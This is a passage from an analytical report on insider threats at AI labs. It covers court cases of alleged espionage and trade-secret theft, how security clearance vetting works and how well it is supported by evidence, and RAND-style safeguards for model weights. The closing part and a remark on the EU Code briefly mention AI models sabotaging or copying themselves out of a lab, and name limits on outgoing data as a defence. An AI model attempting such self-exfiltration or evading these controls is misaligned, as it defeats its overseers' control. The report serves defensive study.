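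Case histories are better evidence about procedures than about people. They show, even without a comparison group, that Ames's bank records went unexamined and that the warnings about Teixeira never reached the security office. In both cases, it is fairly clear that acting sooner would have limited the damage. But a lab can't use these histories to estimate how often a stricter rule would penalize the wrong person. That would require knowing how many other airmen received similar warnings about classified material and leaked nothing, and the Air Force doesn't appear to have published that number.

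## What do insider cases at AI and technology companies show?

AI companies lack the investigators and legal powers behind a government clearance, and they have only a few public cases to learn from. Three involve engineers accused of taking, or trying to take, an employer's secrets. A jury has convicted one, another is awaiting trial, and the third faces a civil claim. The fourth case involves people who apply for technology jobs under false names.

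### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, attended MIT and Berkeley, and become a permanent resident in 2020, and that his citizenship interview was due in November 2026 (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). Prosecutors don't appear to dispute any of this, so a background check would presumably have confirmed a strong education and a long career at Bay Area technology companies.

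OpenAI's leaders discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments in one conference room. Alfozan had no authority to enter it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of the room's television. A recording of those meetings could reveal OpenAI's technical progress and strategy to someone who had never opened a restricted file.

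OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days later. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, and prosecutors say the footage also showed him entering and checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company says it has evidence that he planned to hide more devices elsewhere in the office.

Prosecutors have not said why Alfozan might have wanted the recordings, but they say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. Plenty of engineers would give a recruiter the same answer, so those messages are weak evidence of spying.

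The two sides also disagree about his travel plans. Prosecutors say he was "mere days" from fleeing to Saudi Arabia when agents arrested him. His lawyers say he had bought the family's one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, because the couple planned to spend his paternity leave there with their newborn son. His wife and son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. That suggests somebody in the Saudi government wanted to help the family, but it is weak evidence of what Alfozan intended in September.

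Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage, and OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. In requesting his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that this wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

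On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan with an ankle monitor on a $1 million bond. He had to pay half, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The judge cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, and he is presumed innocent.

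Even if the jury convicts Alfozan, it is hard to see what an interviewer could have noticed in July 2025. His nationality was the obvious thing to flag, but a lab that acted on it would have had to suspect every other Saudi engineer. A rule that staff must report approaches from foreign officials might have been more useful. Alfozan would have had to disclose the royal's offers or break the rule by hiding them. But foreign ventures approach AI engineers all the time, so most reports would describe harmless contact.

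### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019. He signed an agreement to keep Google's secrets and not to take on competing work. He wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, so he had authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that held them and the software that coordinated them.

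The dates in this table come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| June 2022 | Emails from the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, show that he has offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding stays in China and joins meetings to raise money for Rongshu |
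| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends, after more than 1,000 files |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding has founded his own AI company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more Google files, this time from China |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that the files were a record of his own work, and signs a statement that he has destroyed all copies |
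| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, suspends his access and searches his past activity |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

Google already logged file transfers, used software to detect data leaving its network, and compared where staff scanned their badges with where they logged in. It still took 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. One reason may be that he worked slowly. He took a thousand files over almost a year, about three a day, which would be easy to miss in a large company's ordinary traffic. His method of copying also helped him avoid immediate detection.

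The monitoring did work in December 2023, when Google noticed the new uploads within days. But Ding then gave the investigator an innocent explanation, and Google doesn't seem to have searched his earlier activity until three weeks later. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that prosecutors presented evidence at trial that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If so, he did it after assuring Google in writing that he had destroyed everything. An immediate search of his earlier activity might have stopped him, but suspending his access on 8 December wouldn't have, because the files were already in his personal account.

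Ding also asked a colleague to scan his badge occasionally while he was travelling, and security footage showed the colleague doing so on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague may not have meant any harm, since people do small favours for workmates they like, and a badge system doesn't verify who is holding the badge.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the others (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had, at most, "developed an intent to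 make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Ding's lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury still found that he stole trade secrets.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Each theft count carried up to ten years and he received less than one, so a lab shouldn't rely on long sentences to deter its staff.

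The judge saw Ding as a self-interested thief who wanted to build a start-up. If that is right, a lab that screened only for links to foreign intelligence services would have been looking for the wrong thing. His undeclared jobs were a better clue. By April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive was telling investors that Ding was its technology chief, so a periodic check of staff members' outside business interests might have exposed him eight months earlier, though nobody knows whether such a check would have uncovered what was said at investor meetings in China.

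The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for 19 months at a company with Google's resources, a trained one could presumably do better.

### Xuechen Li and the move to a rival

Li joined xAI in 2024, after a doctorate at Stanford, and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal device shortly before he resigned in July. xAI says that it discovered the copying in August, after he had left, when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li then admitted taking files and trying to hide it.

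A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or other competitors. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it neither wanted nor had xAI's secrets (Konduparty, 2026).

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached employees and encouraged them to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. In June she dismissed it for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

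The June ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it didn't decide whether Li took anything. That is the subject of xAI's separate case against him.

If xAI's account is right, Li resembles the departing employees in the British law firm's files, most of whom wanted an advantage in their next job. The most useful time to check would have been after he accepted the new job and before his last day. The lab might not know about the job, but it could see a large share sale if it ran the sale itself. Selling shares is usually innocent, so a sale alone would justify no more than a look at recent downloads.

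The case also shows a risk for the hiring lab. Judge Lin noted that employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and a candidate keen to impress may say too much. An interviewer can tell every candidate at the start not to share anything confidential. If a candidate still offers a rival's secrets, that is better evidence of how they would treat the new lab's secrets than any answer about values.

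### Applicants under false identities

Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they join. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence than the many hypothetical risks companies list in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, because it describes something that had already happened and investors could sue if it were false. In the filing, Anthropic didn't say how many of these applicants there were, who sent them or whether any were hired.

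The best-documented group of applicants using false identities comes from North Korea. The government sends skilled programmers abroad, often to China or Russia, to earn foreign currency in remote jobs. A worker applies under a stolen American identity, and the employer posts a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps the laptop switched on so that the worker can control it from overseas. Many of these workers do the job for the salary, but some have stolen data and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid.

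In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a large television network and a Silicon Valley technology firm. She had kept dozens of the workers' company laptops in her home. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other firms' staff in computer security, reported in 2024 that it had hired one of these workers for its internal AI team. Interviewers spoke to him on four video calls and checked that his face matched the photo on his application. A background check found no problems. But the interviewers had compared his face with an AI-altered photo he had supplied himself, and the background check had investigated the real American whose identity he was using.

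The new employee's company laptop started loading malicious software as soon as he received it. KnowBe4's security software raised an alarm, and when staff contacted him, he said he was trying to fix a problem with his router. They cut off the laptop about 25 minutes after the alarm. New employees had very limited access at first, and the company says he reached none of its data.

Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, caught a suspected North Korean hacker while he was applying for a job. He joined his first call under a different name from the one on his CV, and his voice sometimes changed, as if somebody were coaching him. Other firms had shared a list of email addresses linked to North Korean hackers, and his was on it. Kraken's security team kept him in the hiring process to learn more about his methods. In the last interview they asked him to hold up his identity document, confirm where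 he was and recommend a restaurant in the city where he claimed to live, but he couldn't answer convincingly.

These interviewers did better than the lie-detection experiments would predict because they already suspected him and asked questions whose answers they could check. He might have done well in a friendlier interview about his work, since many of these applicants can program.

A lab could stop much of this identity fraud by asking new staff to collect their laptops in person and show a passport to someone trained to examine it. That would be inconvenient for remote hires but would cost far less than a full background investigation. KnowBe4 and Kraken chose to publish cases that ended well for them, so the hundreds of employers in Chapman's case are probably a better guide to how often ordinary checks fail.

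### What could have caught them?

The three engineers had been in their jobs for about one to three years when the conduct began or allegedly began. To screen them out at hiring, an employer would have had to predict what they would do much later. An integrity test might have detected a general tendency to break rules, but scores on these tests are only weakly related to theft, so a test was unlikely to do so in any one case.

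Monitoring looks much better than hiring checks in the table below, partly because these cases became public through the courts, where prosecutors and companies present logs, recordings and footage. As with the spy cases, the table omits anyone whom an interview or background check kept out. The last column therefore shows only that hiring checks didn't stop these people, not that the checks are useless.

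These cases show that an alert is useful only if somebody follows it up properly. KnowBe4's staff didn't accept the new employee's excuse and isolated his laptop within half an hour. Google accepted a signed statement from Ding and reviewed his records only three weeks later, after learning about his company from another source. The CIA made a similar mistake with Ames. It thought an innocent explanation for his money was plausible and was slow to check it.

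The middle five columns are inferences from the facts above and assume that the allegations against Alfozan and Li are true. Interviews, integrity tests, background checks and identity checks refer to those done at hiring, and monitoring refers to monitoring on the job.

| Case | Interview | Integrity test | Background check | Identity check | Monitoring | What did catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
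| Alfozan (alleged) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, as his history seems genuine | No | Yes, of rooms more than files | Staff found the recorder, and footage pointed to him |
| Ding | Unlikely | Unlikely | No, but a later check of outside jobs might have | No | Yes, but it missed the first uploads | An alert about new uploads, then news of his investor pitch, which led to a search of old logs |
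| Li (alleged) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Yes, ideally before he left | A review of security logs after he left, by xAI's account |
| False identities | Sometimes, with checkable questions | No | Not if the stolen identity is clean | Yes, if done in person | Yes, from the first day | Kraken: a shared list of email addresses and a live identity check. KnowBe4: security software |

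## How does structured security vetting work, and is there evidence that it does?

KnowBe4's background check failed because it covered the wrong person. But even a commercial check of the right person usually covers little more than criminal records and past jobs. The US government investigates much more than that before it gives people access to secrets, and the main proposals for vetting lab staff borrow from its system. In October 2022, about 5.4 million people were eligible for access to secrets or for other sensitive posts, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

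### From questionnaire to decision

A clearance starts when an agency or contractor needs someone for classified work. The applicant fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and former colleagues. The collection of information is structured because everyone who needs the same clearance goes through the same steps.

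An official called an adjudicator then makes the decision, using the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). They cover allegiance, foreign influence, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints the directive.

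Each guideline explains the concern, then lists what counts against a person and what can outweigh those facts. Under "outside activities", for example, hiding a second job counts against an employee, but giving the job up after learning that it conflicts with their duties counts in their favour.

The adjudicator must weigh all this under the directive's "whole-person concept". The directive lists nine things to consider about any worrying conduct, such as how serious it was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and whether it is likely to happen again. It sets no points or pass mark. The decision must be "an overall common sense judgment", and any doubt counts against the applicant. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator can also recommend approval with a warning, or with conditions that manage a specific risk.

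Suppose an engineer called Priya applies. She owes $45,000 on credit cards and missed eight payments after losing her job, but she has kept to a repayment plan for the past year. She has lived in the United States for 15 years. Every week she phones her brother, who works for a state-owned telecoms company abroad.

One adjudicator clears her, because she had a good reason for the debt and her life is in America. Another denies her clearance, because a foreign government could threaten her brother and offer to pay off her credit cards. Both have followed SEAD 4. If the directive assigned points to each fact and set a pass mark, they would have to reach the same answer, though it might be the wrong one.

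A fixed rule decides the simplest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the body that oversees federal vetting reform, counts 39 agencies, out of a target of 68, that use software to approve less complex files. People therefore still judge cases like Priya's, where two adjudicators are most likely to disagree.

### A comparison with violence-risk assessment

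Psychiatrists and psychologists use a similar method, structured professional judgment, to assess whether a patient or prisoner will be violent. Researchers have tested it far more thoroughly than clearances, because violence is much more common than espionage and easier to count.

One of the best-known instruments is the HCR-20, which lists 20 risk factors. Ten concern the person's history, such as past violence and drug use. Five concern their present state of mind, and five their future circumstances, such as where they will live. The assessor reads the file, usually interviews the person, and rates each factor as present, partly present or absent. They then explain in writing why the person has been violent, imagine how it could happen again and plan how to prevent it. Finally, they rate the risk as low, moderate or high. The HCR-20 has no cut-off score, so someone with few risk factors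 can still get a high rating if they have made a credible threat.

Assessors agree fairly well about the factors. Studies typically report a correlation of about 0.8 between different assessors' totals. Agreement on the final rating varies more.

Assessors can also favour whoever hired them. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic experts to score the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The "prosecution" experts tended to give higher risk scores, especially on a checklist that required more interpretation. A lab's vetting officer could feel similar pressure to approve people when a research team is short of staff, or to refuse them just after a leak.

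Structured professional judgment has a mixed record against purely statistical tools. In 2009 Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon pooled results from 118 groups of sexual offenders. The table converts their results into the polygraph review's measure of accuracy, on which guessing would give 50 per cent. It compares people who committed another sexual offence with people who didn't.

| Method | Chance that the reoffender scored higher |
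|---|---|
| Statistical tool | about 68% |
| Structured professional judgment | about 63% |
| Unstructured judgment | about 62% |

On these figures, giving assessors a list but leaving them the final decision helped very little. However, only six of the studies covered structured professional judgment, so the small gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

For violence in general, the methods look closer in accuracy. A 2010 comparison of nine instruments by Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid found that nearly all of them, including the HCR-20, predicted violence about equally well. But researchers often test the HCR-20 by adding up the 20 ratings, which turns it into a mechanical rule and leaves out the assessor's final judgment. In a study of 100 forensic patients, the final judgment added some predictive accuracy beyond the total score. One of the HCR-20's developers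 led that study, and a 2013 review found that the designers of such tools report much stronger results than independent researchers do.

A lab could reasonably expect a fixed list of factors to make its assessors look at the same things and agree more often, but not to be as accurate as the HCR-20. The HCR-20's factors come from studies that followed violent and non-violent people for years, and nobody has comparable data on spies.

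Harmful insiders are also much rarer than offenders in studies of violence prediction. A 2012 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues covered nearly 25,000 people, about a quarter of whom went on to offend. The instruments for predicting violence correctly flagged 92 per cent of the people who became violent and correctly cleared 36 per cent of those who did not. At a lab with five harmful insiders among 5,000 staff, a test with those figures would flag nearly two-thirds of everyone. A flagged person would have only a 0.14 per cent chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1 per cent for staff overall.

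### The evidence behind the thirteen guidelines

A 1995 presidential order requires people with security clearances to have ten qualities, including loyalty, honesty and sound judgment. Only one, citizenship, can be checked directly. According to an official review released under freedom-of-information law by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2016), the guidelines address this problem by replacing abstract virtues with behaviour that an investigator can observe. This assumes that the behaviour reveals the virtue.

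To test that assumption, the reviewers commissioned a literature search and consulted academics and security officials. They mainly looked for studies that linked the behaviour in the guidelines to actual security breaches, from minor violations to espionage, but found few. Most of the evidence concerned similar behaviour, such as ordinary misconduct at work.

Some of that evidence supports the guidelines. People with a criminal record are more likely to break rules at work, although no study measured how much more likely they are to break security rules. Adjudicators learn to discount an old crime if the person seems unlikely to reoffend. This assumes that someone unlikely to commit another crime is also unlikely to leak secrets, but the reviewers found no direct test of this.

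Money problems had better support as a warning sign, for two reasons. Debt gives people a motive to sell secrets, and impulsive people are more likely both to get into debt and to break rules. The second reason wouldn't apply to someone whose debts came from a hospital bill.

The guidelines treat attachment to another country as a source of divided loyalty. This may be both their weakest assumption and the one that matters most to AI labs. Some of the research supports it, but the research also suggests that people can identify with two countries and shift between them without feeling torn. A rule that gave too much weight to foreign ties would affect a large part of a lab's staff. In 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a count that Just Security cites.

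Where the reviewers had no suitable studies, they relied on officials' experience, and where that was lacking, on arguments they considered self-evident. Their conclusion that the guidelines were sound is a reasonable professional opinion, but it doesn't show that people who meet the guidelines betray fewer secrets.

The literature search dates from 2009, before SEAD 4. But SEAD 4 kept thirteen guidelines, and the Department of Energy didn't expect its changes to lead to different decisions. So the criticism still applies unless later research has filled the gap.

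Even with good records, the effect of vetting on betrayal would be hard to measure. PERSEREC's count of American spies includes 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 14 per decade. Suppose that number fell to seven in the decade after a reform. Even if the reform had no effect, chance alone would split the 21 cases at least that unevenly in its favour about one time in ten. Researchers would also have to wait for the spies to be caught, which took 16 years with Ana Montes.

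### Time, cost and consistency

How long vetting takes is much easier to measure than whether it works. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that contractors' employees wait 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, including 117 for the decision. Judging the case is therefore the longest stage of both, though the case presumably spends most of that time in a queue.

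Older figures are less reliable. GAO checked data from seven agencies and found that 86 per cent of the figures on timeliness were wrong, a third by at least 20 per cent. Because of a faulty method, much of what Congress and the public heard between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

In the early 2020s the government charged agencies roughly $5,500 for a Top Secret investigation and about $400 for a Secret one. At the higher price, a lab would pay $275,000 to investigate 50 people with access to its weights and $27.5 million to investigate 5,000 staff. Waiting eight months for a senior researcher would probably cost more than investigating them.

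Refusals are uncommon. In official reports from the early 2010s, the refusal rate was several per cent at the CIA and the National Security Agency, and close to zero at some other agencies. Suppose an agency refuses 5 per cent of applicants, and one applicant in 1,000 would become a harmful insider. Even if the agency refused every such applicant, 98 per cent of the people it refused would not have become harmful insiders. Some of them might still have been careless with secrets, which is a legitimate reason to refuse them.

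A low denial rate also makes agreement between adjudicators look better than it is. Two adjudicators who each refused 5 per cent of applicants at random would agree on about 90 per cent of files, because both would approve most people. A useful test would give adjudicators the same difficult files and measure how often they refused the same people. The Performance Accountability Council tracks speed, enrolment and rejected forms, but none of its published measures covers agreement between adjudicators or the effect of vetting on betrayal.

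The collection stage can also be less structured in practice than on paper. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the largest private contractor for federal background investigations, of signing off at least 665,000 investigations without the required review. The company later gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the case. A lab that hires an outside firm to do its vetting should itself check a sample of the files.

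### Checking people who already have access

Until recently the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. An employee could get into serious trouble soon after one review and hear nothing from the government until the next. Continuous vetting replaces those reviews with automated checks of public and government records. An arrest, for example, triggers an alert that an investigator looks into. The government stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

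The change is behind schedule. The Performance Accountability Council rates progress on risk management as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. By mid-2026 the government had enrolled only 54 per cent of staff in positions of public trust that don't involve secrets, although it had meant to enrol all of them by September 2025. The work of following up alerts also helped push the number of pending investigations from about 101,000 to 121,000 in a single quarter.

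Automated checks can only find what somebody has recorded. They might have prompted questions about Aldrich Ames's finances, but they would have missed the warnings about Jack Teixeira, which his unit didn't pass on to security officials. An employee who spies out of conviction and stays out of debt may never trigger an alert.

The slow roll-out means researchers could compare people whom the government enrolled early with people in similar jobs whom it enrolled later, and measure how soon each group's security violations were discovered. This would show whether continuous vetting finds ordinary problems faster. It probably wouldn't show whether continuous vetting stops spies, because there are too few of them.

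### Versions for AI labs

Thiergart and colleagues have adapted the clearance system for companies. Their draft standard assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of model weights. The checks and duties increase with each level.

| Level | Checks and duties |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks; at level 1, new screening every 18 months |
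| 3 | Must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and their referees, and notice of travel |
| 5 | Also intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving, and new screening every 13 months |

Some of these duties closely match the known cases. Linwei Ding's role at Rongshu would have broken the limit on second jobs, and a duty to report foreign contacts would have covered the Saudi offers that prosecutors describe in the Alfozan case. Both rules depend on the employee telling the truth, but a lab that discovers a lie can act on a clear breach without having to prove espionage.

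At all five levels, staff would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The lighter checks that Just Security proposes for most employees seem better for people who can't reach anything sensitive. The completed forms would also be a target for theft. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had stolen its background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service that stole a lab's forms would learn which engineers had debts or vulnerable relatives.

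A private lab also can't search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues admit that company vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough against the most capable states without government help. They leave the criteria for approving or refusing people to a separate document, so it's unclear from the draft standard alone how much of the decision would rest on judgment.

Just Security starts from export law instead. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence and chip companies manage this with technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the company screens those people, trains staff and checks its own compliance. An AI lab's plan would include logging prompts to internal models and their outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that isn't in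 any file.

These plans can screen people by conduct as well as by nationality. One set of American arms-export rules includes screening for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. Ding's months in China and his work for Rongshu would have been relevant, if Google had known about them. But an American engineer who planned to take files to an American rival would have nothing to declare, so a technology control plan can't replace a wider insider-threat programme.

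In June 2026 the US government briefly used a much cruder rule. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The rule was perfectly consistent, but it treated a foreign researcher who had worked at the company for several years the same as a foreigner the company knew nothing about.

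### What governments ask for and offer

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Its security measures include background checks on people who could access a model's weights. Meta declined to sign the Code when it appeared in 2025. New laws in California and New York require labs to describe how they manage risks from internal use of their models and to follow those plans, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans.

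The American government has also offered to help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. These "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared intelligence about threats and joint security exercises, so officials could meet the instruction without helping to vet anybody. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the effort is voluntary and that officials had 120 days, until early October, to set it up.

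Government help would fill the biggest gap in private vetting, since only the government can check a name against its own intelligence. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the secret information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect the agencies' sources, but a lab that received a negative recommendation without reasons couldn't tell whether the evidence was strong, such as an intercepted message, or weak, such as a cousin's employer. The employee would have even less chance to correct a mistake.

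### What the labs say they do

The four largest American labs disclose little about vetting. Most of what they have made public concerns buildings and senior appointments. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation based partly on unnamed sources.

OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and closed-off areas. An FBI veteran runs its corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Such limits on access can work without anyone predicting who will be dishonest.

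Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told a newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and it tells job applicants that it collects background-check information. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether it judges people by written criteria or by an experienced officer's impression. Former intelligence officers know how spies work, but at a lab they will get as little feedback on their decisions as any other manager.

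In February 2026, Anthropic said that its security standard at the time didn't cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. The Ding case revealed how Google monitored its staff, but not how Google DeepMind vets its researchers today.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that all four companies had agreed to minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" could include staff vetting or mean only how a company tests and approves its models, and it won't be clear which until the standards are published.

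Labs have a good reason not to publish their vetting methods, since an infiltrator could prepare for them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* therefore recommends that labs report to regulators in confidence. The reports would describe background checks for high-risk jobs, list security violations and give the number of people the lab had flagged. A regulator could learn more by also asking how often two assessors, working separately on the same file, reached the same decision.

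## What protects model weights from someone who passed the screening?

Any vetting scheme will pass some people who later cause harm. A lab can still stop them from leaving with the weights if it limits what each person can do alone. These limits work without anyone having to guess who is dishonest, but they also hinder honest staff.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND grouped defences for model weights into five security levels, drawing largely on interviews with 32 experts. Each level is designed for a more capable attacker than the one before. The table lists some of the measures relevant to insiders.

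| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff get access, and the system logs it |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Few people can copy weights, and copying needs several approvals |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how much data can leave |
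| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Outside live products, weights stay on a completely isolated network, and nobody enters unsupervised |

RAND left insiders out of the second level's threat model, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about each level after that. Some thought the third level would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

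RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet reach the fifth level. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a way to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion.

### What each safeguard stops

The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access to the weights. At its third security level, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy them. Another 50 could work on them directly in a sealed-off room, and 100 could run their own code on them through a channel that limits output. Everyone else would use software that sends text or training data to the model and returns results without revealing the weights. These limits stop most potential thieves, whatever their motive, but they also narrow a foreign intelligence service's recruiting targets to those 20 people.

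Separating projects keeps an engineer on one team from reading another team's code and plans. This hinders an infiltrator who takes an ordinary job and then looks around, and a self-interested thief who wants to offer a competitor more than their own work. It wouldn't have stopped Linwei Ding from taking Google files that he needed for his job.

The *two-person integrity* rule requires two authorised people to carry out a sensitive action together. The US military has long used such a rule for nuclear weapons. Under Thiergart and colleagues' scheme, two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is in a room that gives access to the weights. A lab could also split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither half works alone. The rule stops a lone thief or saboteur, and a second person may notice a colleague's careless mistake.

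Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data can slow their theft. At the fourth level, RAND suggests hardware that lets out no more than, for example, 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Copying everything would then take 20 years. But a thief could take a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight instead of 16, which would take five years. RAND warns that a quarter of the model might be enough to be dangerous, and stealing a quarter of the compressed copy would take 15 months. RAND therefore advises labs to set the limit as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

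The limit works the same way against an infiltrator, a blackmailed employee or a hacker using a stolen login. Thiergart and colleagues note that many of these defences would also hinder an AI model that tried to copy itself out of the lab. The limit does little to protect short pieces of information, such as a training method that an engineer can memorise.

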